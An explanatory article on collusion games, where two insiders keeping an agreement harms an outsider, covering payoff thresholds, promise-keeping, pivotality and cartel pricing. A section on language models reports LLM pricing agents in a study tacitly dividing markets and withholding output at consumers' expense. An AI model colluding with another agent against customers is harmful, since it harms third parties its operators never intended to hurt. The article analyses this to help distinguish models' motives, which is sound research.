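# Collusion games: when two players' cooperation harms an excluded third party

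## The game, its three parties and the objectives it sets apart

A collusion game is a two-player dilemma in which keeping an agreement helps both players and harms a third party who has no move in the game. In price-fixing, the standard case, two sellers agree to charge more, and both earn more if they stick to the agreement, while their customers pay the higher price. The game comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and economists use it to study cartels and corruption. The usual reasons for approving of cooperation conflict here, because a player who keeps the agreement is faithful to a partner but harms the third party. A player who breaks it may be protecting the third party, or may just want the money.

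### The prisoner's dilemma

The collusion game builds on the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first tried out on colleagues in 1950. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two bank robbers sit in separate cells and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

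The game has four payoffs. A player who defects (confesses) while the partner cooperates (stays silent) gets the temptation payoff, T. Each gets the reward, R, if both cooperate, and the punishment, P, if both defect. A player who cooperates alone gets the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player more than cooperating does, whether the partner cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S). So two self-interested players both defect and get P, although both would have got R by cooperating. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) gives a further condition that is usually added, R > (S + T)/2. It ensures that two players do better by cooperating every time than by taking turns to exploit each other.

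### Adding an agreement and an outsider

In a collusion game, two players, the *insiders*, first agree, openly or tacitly, that each will make the cooperative move. Each player then cooperates by *keeping* the agreement or defects by *breaking* it, and nobody enforces it. The *outsider* is a person or group that has no move in the game but whose payoff depends on what the insiders do.

Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, call oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, the "quintessential illustration" of this game. Each seller earns most if the other keeps to the high price while it charges a little less and takes the customers. If both undercut, both earn less. Customers benefit when that happens, because under the agreement those who still buy pay more, and others go without something they would have bought at the lower price. Johnsen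 and Kvaløy (2018), in *Conspiracy Against the Public*, describe the cartel in lysine, an additive for animal feed, whose five members doubled the world price for several years. One member was recorded saying, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy."

Bribery can have the same structure. Suppose a builder bribes an inspector, in two instalments, to pass an unsafe building. The builder gets the permit and the inspector gets the money, while the tenants bear the risk. Either insider can cheat the other. The inspector can keep the first instalment and do nothing, or the builder can take the permit and never pay the second.

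The third case is a dam that Zhurakhovska (2014) mentions in *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas*, built by people near a river's source who know it will deprive those near the estuary of water. Suppose that two upstream towns have agreed to split the cost. Each would prefer that the other pay for the whole dam, but both prefer sharing the cost to having no dam. The people downstream, who were not consulted, lose water as the dam rises. This harm is a side effect, whereas a cartel's extra profit comes directly from its customers. The game has the same structure in both cases because it includes only who gains and who loses, not what anyone intended.

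Adam Smith described the pattern in *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776. He wrote that people of the same trade seldom meet, even for amusement, without the conversation ending in "a conspiracy against the public, or in some contrivance to raise prices" (reprinted in Harper's Magazine as *Smith on the Conspiracies of Tradesmen*, 2008). Smith thought that no law consistent with liberty could prevent such meetings, and asked only that the law not encourage them. He never proposed outlawing cartels, according to Economics Observatory's *What would Adam Smith make of modern competition policy*. Modern competition law bans them, and makes it an offence even to be in the room when others discuss fixing prices.

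Smith also saw the dilemma that conspirators face. In an extract published by the Adam Smith Institute, he observes that a voluntary combination lasts only while "every single trader continues of the same mind". One trader who starts selling cheaper can bring it down. When employers combine to hold down wages, a master who breaks ranks helps the workers, but Smith notes that doing so is unpopular and earns him the reproach of his neighbours and the other masters.

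### How the harm enters the payoffs

Write *h* for the harm, the amount that the outsider loses each time one insider keeps the agreement. In the order first insider, second insider, outsider, the payoffs are:

| | Second insider keeps | Second insider breaks |
|---|---|---|
| First insider keeps | R, R, −2h | S, T, −h |
| First insider breaks | T, S, −h | P, P, 0 |

When h is zero, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The insiders' payoffs do not depend on h, so a player who considers only its own earnings faces the same choice however much the outsider could lose.

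The harm adds up in this way in only some experiments. It does in Johnsen and Kvaløy's, where each student who broke the agreement sent a fixed sum to a student organisation, so the organisation lost twice as much if both students kept the agreement as if only one did. In the experiment that Zhurakhovska ran with Christoph Engel, the passive participant lost the full amount whether one insider or both kept the agreement. That fits a market in which one seller undercuts the other only slightly, so customers still pay nearly the cartel price. A later stage of the same experiment imposed the harm only if both insiders kept the agreement, and *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) uses the same rule.

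The choice of rule determines what a well-meaning insider can accomplish alone. If each keeper does separate damage, breaking always spares the outsider some harm. If one keeper is enough to do all the damage, breaking helps the outsider only when the partner also breaks. If the damage requires two keepers, a single breaker prevents all of it. A player who keeps under the one-keeper rule may therefore care a good deal about the outsider but expect breaking to do no good.

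### Four objectives

What a player should do depends on what the player is after.

Under the *selfish objective*, a player maximises only its own payoff. In a single round, the player breaks regardless of h, because breaking gives it a higher payoff whatever the other player does, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

*Insider-only welfare* is the sum of the two insiders' payoffs, with the outsider left out. A player who maximises this sum compares 2R with S + T if the partner keeps the agreement, and S + T with 2P if the partner breaks it. Axelrod's condition makes 2R the larger in the one comparison. The other comparison favours keeping if S + T is more than 2P, which authors do not usually build into the definition of the dilemma but which holds in many examples of it. Where both conditions hold, an insider-only player keeps the agreement whatever the partner does. This player is a loyal cartel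 member who takes no notice of the customers. (The lysine remark, taken literally, goes further, since an enemy's loss is something to welcome.)

*All-party welfare* is the sum of everyone's payoffs, including the outsider's. The player makes the same comparisons but subtracts h for each insider who keeps. It keeps while h is small, because the insiders gain more from an act of keeping than the outsider loses, and breaks once h is large enough. If the outsider is a crowd, h is the crowd's total loss. For example, a seller's high price that costs a million customers a cent each does $10,000 of harm, even though no single customer would notice. An insider who defects to protect the outsider automatically harms the other insider, as Zhurakhovska points out, so no move spares both.

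The *promise-keeping norm* is the rule that players do what they agreed to do, whatever the payoffs. A player who follows it keeps an agreement to collude however much it harms the third party, at least if such a promise binds at all, which is open to dispute. In a collusion game, this player makes the same moves as the insider-only player, but for a different reason. If no one has agreed to anything, the insider-only player still cooperates, while the norm alone gives the promise-keeper no guidance.

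Real people mix these. Zhurakhovska gives the example of stealing from one person in order to help another, where selfishness, pity for the victim and sympathy for the beneficiary may all be at work in the same head. The pure types are still useful, because each leads to a definite move. For a single round, with an agreement in place and insider payoffs that meet both conditions above, the moves are these:

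| What the player pursues | No outsider | Outsider, small harm | Outsider, large harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish objective | break | break | break |
| Insider-only welfare | keep | keep | keep |
| All-party welfare | keep | keep | break |
| Promise-keeping norm | keep | keep | keep |

### Why two players are not enough

In an ordinary two-player dilemma, insider-only welfare and all-party welfare are the same number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over their cap without knowing what the other will do. If Rose hands hers over, she may care about Bill in particular or about everyone her choice affects. Bill is the only other person it affects, so both motives lead to the same act, and repeating the experiment a thousand times would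 not distinguish them.

The original prisoner's dilemma story also involves outsiders, including whoever owned the money in the bank and the public, which presumably wants bank robbers in prison. The usual payoff table leaves them out, so the robbers' silence counts as cooperation and their confession as betrayal. Axelrod describes the basic problem of the field as a tension between what is good for the individual in the short run and what is good for the group in the long run. In a collusion game this description is ambiguous, because "the group" can mean the two insiders or everyone concerned, and what is good for one may be very bad for the other.

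### What this has to do with language models

Developers train a language model on examples and rewards, and mostly have to judge what it has learned from how it behaves. Suppose a trained model shares, keeps its word and does well by whoever it is dealing with. It could have learned to give weight to everyone's interests, to serve the parties in front of it, or to honour agreements as such. Models that learned any of these would pass the same tests as long as the tests involved nobody else. They would behave differently when, say, a shop hands its pricing to a model and a rival shop's model proposes that both stop discounting, at their customers' expense.

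In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of language-model agents a simulated market in two goods and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not talk to each other. Many of the models still divided the goods between them, and a few also held back output at the consumers' expense. Since the agents were told to pursue profit, the result is only weak evidence about what a model pursues without such an instruction. Lin and colleagues write that the inductive biases of such agents, the leanings they bring to situations that training did not settle, are poorly understood, and that a firm may deploy one without foreseeing that it will collude.

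Adding an outsider is not enough to reveal those leanings, because when the harm is large, both the all-party player and the selfish player break the agreement. Someone who watches a model undercut a price-fixing partner once cannot tell whether it did so to protect the customers or to win the sale. Mistaking the second motive for the first could be serious, since a selfish model would readily fix prices in any setting where doing so was profitable. A third kind of player, who would gladly have kept the agreement with a reliable partner but expects this one to cheat, also breaks it. Engel and Zhurakhovska had this possibility in mind when they paid their participants to guess how many of the others had cooperated.

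A single decision to keep is also ambiguous. It may come from loyalty to the partner, respect for a promise or, if the harm is small, concern for everyone. Of the four pure types, only the all-party player changes its move as the harm, h, grows. It keeps until h reaches a certain size, its *switching point*, which depends on the payoffs, and breaks beyond that. The selfish player breaks at every level of h, while the insider-only player and the promise-keeper keep at every level.

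## How large the harm must be before welfare favours breaking the agreement

A small numerical example is enough to find the all-party player's switching point. Each insider starts with 2 and the outsider with 6. An insider who keeps the agreement pays 1, the partner gains 3 as a result, and the outsider loses h. An insider who breaks it pays nothing, gives nothing and does no harm. With h = 3 the payoffs are as follows, in the order first insider, second insider, outsider:

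| | Second insider keeps | Second insider breaks |
|---|---|---|
| First insider keeps | 4, 4, 0 | 1, 5, 3 |
| First insider breaks | 5, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 6 |

The insiders face a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 1 more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it, whatever the other does. Together they earn 8 if both keep it, 6 if one does and 4 if neither does. Including the outsider's payoff changes these totals to 8, 9 and 10, which reverses the ranking of the three outcomes.

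The four objectives lead players to compare different numbers:

| What the player pursues | If the partner keeps | If the partner breaks | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish objective | keep 4, break 5 | keep 1, break 2 | break |
| Insider-only welfare | keep 8, break 6 | keep 6, break 4 | keep |
| All-party welfare | keep 8, break 9 | keep 9, break 10 | break |
| Promise-keeping norm | no comparison | no comparison | keep |

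None of these players needs to guess what the partner will do. Whatever the partner chooses, keeping the agreement lowers the player's own payoff by 1, raises the partner's by 3 and lowers the third party's by h. The partner's choice therefore changes the values of keeping and breaking by the same amount.

Researchers often build the dilemma in this way. In *Translucent Players* (2014), which is about why people cooperate in one-shot games, a player who cooperates gives up something to provide the other player with a larger benefit. *Coopshift* (2026) studies cooperation among language models. Three players start with 2 points each, and in one version a player who cooperates loses 0.6 points and gives 0.6 to each of the others. A cooperator ends up with 1.4, 2.0 or 2.6 points, depending on how many of the others cooperate, and a player who does not cooperate gets 0.6 more in each case. The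 experimenters can therefore change the benefit to the others without changing what a cooperator gives up. Raising h likewise does not change the insiders' payoffs.

### The threshold

Hold the partner's move fixed and add up what one act of keeping does. The keeper loses 1, the partner gains 3 and the outsider loses h, so the total changes by 2 − h. An all-party player keeps when h is below 2, breaks when h is above 2, and has no preference when h is exactly 2. In general, all-party welfare favours breaking when

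h > partner's gain − keeper's cost.

The right-hand side is the insiders' combined gain from keeping the agreement once. The more profitable the agreement is, the more harm an all-party player will accept. If the partner gained 10 instead of 3, this player would keep the agreement until h reached 9. With the original gain of 3 and h = 1, it knowingly takes 1 from the outsider because the insiders together gain 2.

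The harm can also be negative, meaning that the third party benefits from the agreement. *Not 'Just the two of us'* (Van der Iest, Dijkstra and Stokman, 2011) compares a price cartel with fishermen who have agreed to respect a catch quota. Each fisherman does better by overfishing, just as each cartel member does better by undercutting, so the two situations can't be distinguished by the insiders' payoffs alone. Consumers, however, benefit from a stable supply of fish, so they want the fishermen to keep their agreement and the cartel to break its own.

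When both insiders break the agreement instead of keeping it, the outsider gains but the insiders lose. With h = 3, the outsider gains 6 and each insider loses 2. In a dilemma without an outsider, both players prefer both keeping to both breaking, so there is no need to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Here, the claim that both should break depends on adding up different people's gains and losses, and anyone who rejects such sums has no reason to accept the threshold.

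### When solving the dilemma makes things worse

Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977) that many social norms exist to get people out of prisoner's dilemmas. A norm backed by sanctions helps them reach the outcome they would all prefer but cannot easily reach otherwise. Her examples include paying income tax and keeping promises. Sunstein, in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, a review of the book, thinks too few people appreciate her point that norms or laws should sometimes keep people in the dilemma, as antitrust law does. In the running example, a norm of keeping agreements raises the total when h is below 2 and lowers it when h is above 2.

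Groups have little reason to notice the difference. In *A Hypothesis of Wealth Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) studied the rules whalers used to settle who owned a contested whale, and proposed that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that maximise their members' wealth. His definition includes only the members' own costs and losses, so this is a real-world counterpart of insider-only welfare. *Norms in Law and Economics*, a survey by McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), reports that Ellickson and another legal scholar, Robert Cooter, are optimistic about norms that affect only the group's members but pessimistic about norms between groups, where nobody has an incentive to count the effects on the other side.

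The same survey mentions *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar*, a 1975 case about whether a bar association may expel lawyers on the ground that charging less than a posted minimum fee is unethical. Other lawyers may sincerely think that a colleague who breaks ranks by undercutting the minimum is behaving badly, but clients would presumably disagree.

### Putting weights on the motives

Most players are not pure types. A simple way to describe a mixture is to give the player's own payoff a weight of 1, the partner's payoff a weight of a, the outsider's a weight of b, and the act of keeping a promise a fixed value of c. Compared with breaking, keeping then changes the player's score in four ways. It loses 1 of its own, adds 3a for the partner's gain, subtracts b·h for the outsider's loss, and adds c. The player keeps when the sum of these is positive, that is, when

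3a + c > 1 + b·h.

The pure types are special cases:

| What the player pursues | a | b | c | Keeps when | h = 1 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish objective | 0 | 0 | 0 | never | break | break |
| Insider-only welfare | 1 | 0 | 0 | always | keep | keep |
| All-party welfare | 1 | 1 | 0 | h < 2 | keep | break |
| Promise-keeping norm | 0 | 0 | very large | always | keep | keep |

At h = 3, the all-party player and the selfish player both break the agreement. At h = 1, the selfish player still breaks it to earn the extra 1, but the all-party player keeps it, because the total is now 12 if both players keep it, 11 if one does and 10 if neither does. Testing one value of h on each side of the threshold therefore distinguishes the two kinds of player.

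A natural way to interpret c is as guilt, which McAdams and Rasmusen say people weigh against other considerations. If the guilt stays the same, more people violate a norm when the material benefit of doing so rises. Someone with a moderate c would break a promise for a large enough benefit, while the strict promise-keeper in the table has a c so large that nothing outweighs it. McAdams and Rasmusen also report an argument by the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that norms enforced by guilt are often simpler than the best possible rule. People learn never to break a promise, even when breaking it would do more good. A c that does not change with h represents this simple kind of norm.

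If b is positive, the condition gives a switching point of h = (3a + c − 1)/b. A player who cares about everyone else half as much as about itself (a = b = ½, c = 0) switches at h = 1 instead of 2. If it cares about them a third as much as about itself, the switching point is zero, so it breaks the agreement whenever there is any harm, as a selfish player would.

Different mixtures can also have the same switching point. A player with a = 1, b = ½ and c = 0 counts the outsider at half value and switches at h = 4. A player with a = b = 1 who values a promise at 2 also switches at h = 4. Without the promise, the second player switches at h = 2 and the first still switches at h = 4, so estimating the weights requires varying more than h.

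A player with a negative b wants the outsider to lose, an attitude suggested by the lysine conspirator's remark about customers. With a = 0, b = −1 and c = 0, the player breaks the agreement at h = 0 and keeps it once h exceeds 1, whereas the all-party player switches from keeping to breaking as h rises. Van der Iest and colleagues similarly predict that competitive people, who like to earn more than others, should cooperate at least as readily when cooperation hurts a third party as when it does not affect the third party.

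Van der Iest and colleagues avoid choosing a formula like this one because, if it predicts badly, one cannot tell whether the motive was wrong or only the mathematics expressing it. Their worry applies here, since a weighted sum cannot represent a dislike of unequal outcomes. Suppose that h = 3 and the partner keeps. A player who also keeps gets 4, the same as the partner and 4 more than the outsider. If it breaks, it gets 5, which is 4 more than the partner and 2 more than the outsider, so the gaps are larger overall. If the partner breaks, the gaps are smaller when the player breaks too. A player who dislikes gaps enough will therefore do whatever it expects the partner to do, even though keeping does the same harm whatever the partner does.

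Models of social preferences also usually assume that a person cares equally about everyone else, which here means a = b. Van der Iest and colleagues make this assumption, though they acknowledge that real preferences may be subtler. The assumption would rule out the insider-only player.

### When the harm depends on both insiders

So far each keeper has done separate harm. The totals change if the outsider instead loses 6 only when both insiders keep (the two-keeper rule), or as soon as one of them does (the one-keeper rule):

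| How the harm arises | Both keep | One keeps | Neither keeps | All-party move if partner keeps | All-party move if partner breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeper does 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 | break | break |
| 6 only if both keep | 8 | 12 | 10 | break | keep |
| 6 if at least one keeps | 8 | 6 | 10 | keep | break |

The all-party player now has to guess whether its partner will keep the agreement. Keeping is still worth 2 to the insiders, but it harms the outsider only when it is *pivotal*, meaning that it decides whether the harm happens. Keeping is pivotal under the two-keeper rule if the partner keeps, and under the one-keeper rule if the partner breaks. The player should break when 6 times the chance of being pivotal exceeds 2, which happens when that chance is more than one in three. If the player is 80% sure that its partner will keep, it expects its own keeping to do 4.8 of harm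 under the two-keeper rule, so it breaks, but only 1.2 under the one-keeper rule, so it keeps.

The one-keeper rule can prevent well-meaning players from reaching a higher total. Two all-party players who each expect the other to keep the agreement will both keep it, for a total of 8, although both breaking it would give 10. Neither can raise the total alone, because a single breaker would lower it to 6.

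Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, showed that beliefs about being pivotal affect what people do. They offered students €10 to have a mouse killed, and 46.0% of those who decided alone took the money. Other students decided in groups of eight, with eight mice that would all die if even one member took the money. In these groups 58.6% of members took it, and no group saved its mice. Half of the group members put the chance that all seven others would refuse at 10% or less. For someone who counts eight mice as eight times one mouse, a 10% chance of deciding their fate is equivalent to 0.8 of a mouse, slightly less than the single mouse at stake for a student deciding alone.

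Only one of the 17 students who expected nobody else in their group to take the money took it. But about 18% of those who saw no chance of being pivotal still refused the €10. Falk and Szech suggest that these students may have been following a moral rule whatever the outcome, as a strict promise-keeper would.

People may report whatever belief excuses their choice. Falk and Szech checked this in a second experiment, in which one selfish choice among eight people destroyed a €120 donation to a children's cancer charity. They asked uninvolved people, who had nothing to excuse, to predict the results, and these predictions were very similar to the participants' own beliefs. Neither experiment is a collusion game. The harmful choice was also the profitable one, so the excuse and the money favoured the same choice. In a collusion game under the one-keeper rule, the excuse favours keeping, which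 costs the player money.

The one-keeper rule also makes it hard to say who did the harm. When both insiders keep the agreement, the outsider loses 6, and neither insider could have reduced that loss by breaking alone. *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (2021) addresses this difficulty. A rule against harming others must specify what each person contributes to a joint outcome and the reference point for measuring the loss.

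The reference point determines whether a strict ban on doing harm forbids keeping or breaking the agreement, even when each keeper does separate harm. If harm is measured from the outcome in which both insiders break, a keeper harms the outsider and a breaker harms nobody, so the ban forbids keeping. If it is measured from the outcome in which both keep, a breaker reduces the partner's payoff by 3 and a keeper harms nobody, so the ban forbids breaking. The all-party player avoids this problem by comparing total payoffs, which need no reference point.

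A player's beliefs about the partner can matter even without a special rule about harm, because in many prisoner's dilemmas the cost and benefit of cooperating depend on what the partner does. In the game that van der Iest and colleagues used, the insiders got $3 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected, and a lone defector got $5 while the partner got nothing. In the cartel-like version, the third party got $0 if both cooperated, $2 if one did and $5 if neither did. The three players' combined payoffs are therefore $6, $7 and $7 respectively, so an all-party player should defect if the partner cooperates but has no preference if the partner defects.

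To check how robust the choices were, the experimenters then asked participants to choose again, hypothetically, with the third party's $5 changed to $3 or $7. The experimenters regarded these changes as small, but they are large for an all-party player, who should cooperate with a defecting partner in the $3 version and defect in the $7 version.

### Many small losses

Suppose each of 1,000 customers loses 0.003 every time a player keeps the agreement. Their losses add up to h = 3, so the all-party player breaks it, although no customer loses more than a thousandth of what the partner gains. The all-party player switches at a loss per customer of 2 divided by the number of customers, which is 0.002 for a thousand customers and 0.000002 for a million. A player who treats "the customers" as a single party with an average loss of 0.003, or who ignores losses too small to notice, will keep the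 agreement.

One can object that a thousand trivial losses are not as bad as one person's loss of 3, since nobody's life is noticeably worse, while the partner would at least notice a gain of 3. A player who accepts this objection has a different idea of welfare, and its switching point will depend on how the harm is spread as well as on its total. The objection would favour cartels, whose customers seldom lose enough individually to complain. McAdams and Rasmusen note that norms seem well suited to controlling harms too small to justify going to court, but the insiders would have to feel bound by the norm.

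### When the money only changes hands

At h = 2 the outsider loses exactly what the insiders gain, so the total is 10 whether both insiders keep the agreement, one does or neither does. The all-party player then has no reason to prefer either move, and any other motive, however slight, determines its choice. It keeps the agreement if it attaches any value to its promise, and breaks it if it gives the outsider's payoff slightly more weight than the insiders'. Choices made close to the threshold are therefore poor evidence of whether a player cares about the outsider at all.

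A transfer of money may still change welfare. *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* measures payoffs in utility, which covers psychological as well as material losses, and a dollar usually matters more to a poorer person. If the outsiders are poor tenants and the insiders are a prosperous builder and inspector, moving $2 from the tenants to the insiders leaves the total amount of money unchanged but makes people worse off overall. A price-fixing agreement is a pure transfer, even in money, only if customers keep buying as much as before, because those who stop buying lose something that no seller gains.

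## Cartel pricing: why the size of the price cut matters

How much a price-fixing agreement harms customers depends on the price. A seller who breaks the agreement also has to decide how far to cut its price, and the size of the cut can reveal a motive that isn't clear from the decision to break the agreement.

### Two sellers with identical goods

Economists call the simplest model of price-setting Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who proposed it in 1883. Two firms sell identical goods, have the same constant cost per unit and set their prices at the same time. Every customer buys from the cheaper firm, and the firms share the customers if their prices are equal. In a single round, two selfish firms both charge what a unit costs them and make no profit.

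Georgiadis's *Module 1*, from a course on market organisation, proves this by ruling out every other pair of prices. If both firms charge the same price above cost, either can cut its price slightly and serve the whole market instead of half. If both charge more than cost but at different prices, the higher-priced firm sells nothing and would do better just below its rival's price. If one firm charges cost and the other charges more, the first could raise its price slightly, remain cheaper and make a profit. *Industrial Organization*, a standard textbook by Belleflamme and Peitz (2009), calls the result the Bertrand paradox because two firms are enough to produce a perfectly competitive outcome.

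### A market in numbers

Suppose customers buy 10 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 2 to make. *Consumer surplus* is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they actually pay, added up over all the units sold. At a price of 6, customers buy 4 units. The keenest buyer would have paid almost 10 and gains nearly 4, while the last gains almost nothing. The average gain is 2, so consumer surplus is 8. The firms earn 4 on each unit, or 16 together.

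| Price | Units sold | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The cartel charges 6 because that price maximizes the firms' profit. Compared with a price of 2, this costs customers 24, of which the firms receive 16. Nobody receives the other 8, which is the *deadweight loss*. Macmillan's *Welfare Effects of Monopoly* defines this as the value of mutually beneficial transactions that do not take place. Here, those transactions are sales to people who would have paid between 2 and 6 for something that costs 2 to make.

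### A small cut and a deep cut

Suppose the firms have agreed to charge 6 and share the profit equally, and one of them knows the other will keep the agreement. If that firm is selfish and charges 5.99 instead, it sells 4.01 units and its profit rises from 8 to 15.9999. Its partner's profit falls from 8 to zero, and customers gain only 0.04.

An all-party player instead cuts the price to 2, the cost of making a unit. It gives up its own profit of 8 and eliminates its partner's, but customers gain 24, so the total rises from 24 to 32. It doesn't cut further because a lower price would attract buyers who value a unit at less than it costs to make. At a price of 1, for example, the total would be 31.5.

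Someone who recorded only whether each player kept the agreement would put these two players in the same category, but their prices, 5.99 and 2, are far apart. (Some language models have undercut a price floor by a single cent.)

The size of the cut can also distinguish players whose motives are mixed. If the partner stays at 6 and the breaker charges x less, joint profit is 16 − x² and consumer surplus is 8 + 4x + x²/2. Suppose that the breaker gives customers a weight of b and its own profit a weight of 1, as in the earlier formula. Its best cut is then

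x = 4b / (2 − b).

With b = 0, the player cuts the price as little as possible. With b = ½ it cuts the price to about 4.67, and with b = 1 it cuts it to 2. The weight on the partner, a, and the value of the promise, c, affect whether the player breaks the agreement but not how far it then cuts the price, because the partner earns nothing after any cut.

The size of the price cut helps distinguish players who switched at the same level of harm in the simpler game. One such pair was a player with a = 1, b = ½ and c = 0 and a player with a = b = 1 who valued its promise at 2. Both would break the agreement in this market, but the first would cut its price to about 4.67 and the second to 2.

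The inference depends on what the breaker expects its partner to do. A selfish firm that expects its rival to charge 4 will charge 3.99, and if each firm expects the other to reason this way, both end up at cost. A price of 2 may therefore reflect fear of being undercut rather than concern for customers. That explanation fails if the breaker can see that its partner has already committed to charging 6. In repeated play, a firm may also cut deeply to punish a partner's earlier cut.

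### Why the loyal insider hardly minds a small cut

An insider-only player prefers to keep the agreement, but only very weakly in this market. Cutting the price to 5.99 transfers the partner's profit of 8 to the player who breaks the agreement and lowers joint profit by only 0.0001. In the earlier example, each time a player kept the agreement, the insiders' joint payoff rose by 2.

A very slight preference for its own earnings could therefore lead an otherwise insider-only player to undercut by a cent, so its choice between 6 and 5.99 is weak evidence of how much it values joint profit. A cut to 4 lowers the insiders' joint profit by 4, and a cut to 2 lowers it by 16. A deep cut is therefore much stronger evidence that the player is not pursuing insider-only welfare.

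The size of the cut also affects how many firms must keep the agreement for customers to be harmed. If one firm charges 2, every customer can buy at 2 even though the other firm still charges 6, so the harm requires both firms to keep the agreement. If a firm cuts by only a cent, the case is close to the one-keeper rule, under which one firm keeping the agreement is enough to cause the harm, except that customers would still suffer nearly all the harm if both firms cut by a cent.

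### When the goods differ

With identical goods, the smallest price difference moves every customer. If the goods differ, some people will pay more for the one they prefer. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a standard formula for this, called logit demand. With their main settings, the share of customers who buy from the first seller is

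q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing, and 0.25 measures how different the goods are. Each unit costs 1 to make. The price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is about 1.92. If the rival stays at that price, the first seller's choices have these results per 100 potential customers:

| First seller's price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
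|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 (keeps the agreement) | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| 1.66 (best for a selfish seller) | 61 | 46 | 107 |
| 1.53 (best for an all-party seller) | 53 | 55 | 108 |
| 1.00 (cost) | 2 | 101 | 103 |

A selfish seller now has to cut its price by much more than a cent to win customers from its rival. That cut raises consumer surplus by about 40% and lowers joint profit by about 9%, so the insider-only player has a reason to keep the agreement.

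The all-party seller no longer cuts its price to cost. At a price of 1, the price difference alone would draw away people who prefer the rival's product, which costs no more to make, and the total would then be lower than after the selfish cut. The best selfish and all-party prices are only 0.13 apart, and their totals differ by less than 1%, so a seller that makes small errors could easily choose the wrong one.

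The contrast is larger if both sellers adjust their prices. Two selfish sellers settle at about 1.47 in a single round, while two all-party sellers settle at 1. A selfish seller's best price is always at least 1.25, whatever it expects its rival to do. A price close to cost is therefore harder to explain by selfishness here than with identical goods.

### When neither firm can serve everyone

The Bertrand model also assumes that either firm could supply the whole market. Belleflamme and Peitz trace the objection to Francis Edgeworth, who pointed out in 1897 that capacity may be limited. Suppose each firm in the original market can make only 3 units. If one charges 2 and the buyers willing to pay the most get its units, the other can charge the remaining customers 4.5 and earn 6.25. Selfish firms therefore no longer settle on a price equal to cost.

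With the partner at 6, a selfish breaker still charges 5.99, but now earns about 12 rather than 16. The all-party player's best choice depends on who gets the cheap units. If it charges 2 and the keenest buyers get all 3 of its units, the partner sells a fourth at 6. The same people still get 4 units, so the total remains 24 and the cut only moves 12 from the firms to customers. If the cheap units go at random to people willing to pay 2, the partner can sell more units to keen buyers who missed out, and the total rises to 27. Belleflamme and Peitz call the question of who gets served at the low price crucial.

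An all-party player with little capacity may therefore have no reason to cut its price, even if it cares about customers. Limited capacity can also keep selfish firms' prices above cost. Belleflamme and Peitz describe a model by Kreps and Scheinkman in which firms choose how much capacity to build before they set prices. If the cost of 2 per unit is the cost of building capacity, selfish firms in this market would build so little that the price settles at about 4.67. In the market without capacity limits, a breaker with b = ½ would stop cutting its price at the same level, so a moderately low price doesn't distinguish a breaker from a selfish firm unless the sellers' capacities are known.

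### How much real cartels overcharge

A cartel's overcharge is the percentage by which its price exceeds the price customers would have paid without it. In the first market it is 200%, far higher than most estimates for real cartels. Boyer and Kotchoni (2015), in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?*, analysed 1,119 estimates from a database compiled by the economist John Connor. The mean was about 45% and the median 23%. A few very large estimates, one of them 1,800%, pulled up the mean. After correcting for biases in the estimates, including those associated with how and where they were published, Boyer and Kotchoni put both the mean and the median at around 16%.

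Padilla, Andreu and colleagues, in *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges*, cite a 2024 edition of Connor's survey, which found a median overcharge of 25% across 709 cartels and 21% for the years 2000 to 2019. They also report that 23% of the cartels in a cleaned data set overcharged by less than 10%. The authors work for a consultancy and serve as expert witnesses in cartel cases, where defendants often argue that the overcharge was small. At the high end, the lysine cartel doubled the world price and, according to an estimate that Johnsen and Kvaløy report, overcharged its customers by $140 million.

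Most of the harm from a modest overcharge is a transfer from customers to the firms. A 25% overcharge in the first market raises the price from 2 to 2.50. Customers lose 3.875, the firms gain 3.75, and the deadweight loss is 0.125, or about 3% of what customers lose. At the cartel price of 6, the deadweight loss is a third of what customers lose. The deadweight loss grows with the square of the price increase.

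Boyer and Kotchoni warn against treating a firm's whole margin over cost as an overcharge, since firms may earn a margin without colluding. In the logit market that Fish and colleagues use, the cartel price of 1.92 is 92% above cost but only about 31% above the price that selfish sellers would reach without colluding.

### Whose money counts

So far, the all-party player has valued a dollar equally whether it goes to customers or owners. If the cartel price is 6, its preference for pricing at cost doesn't depend much on this assumption. Customers gain 24 from a cut to 2 while the firms lose 16, so a dollar would have to matter more than 50% more to the owners to reverse the preference. But if the cartel price is 2.50, a difference of 4% would be enough.

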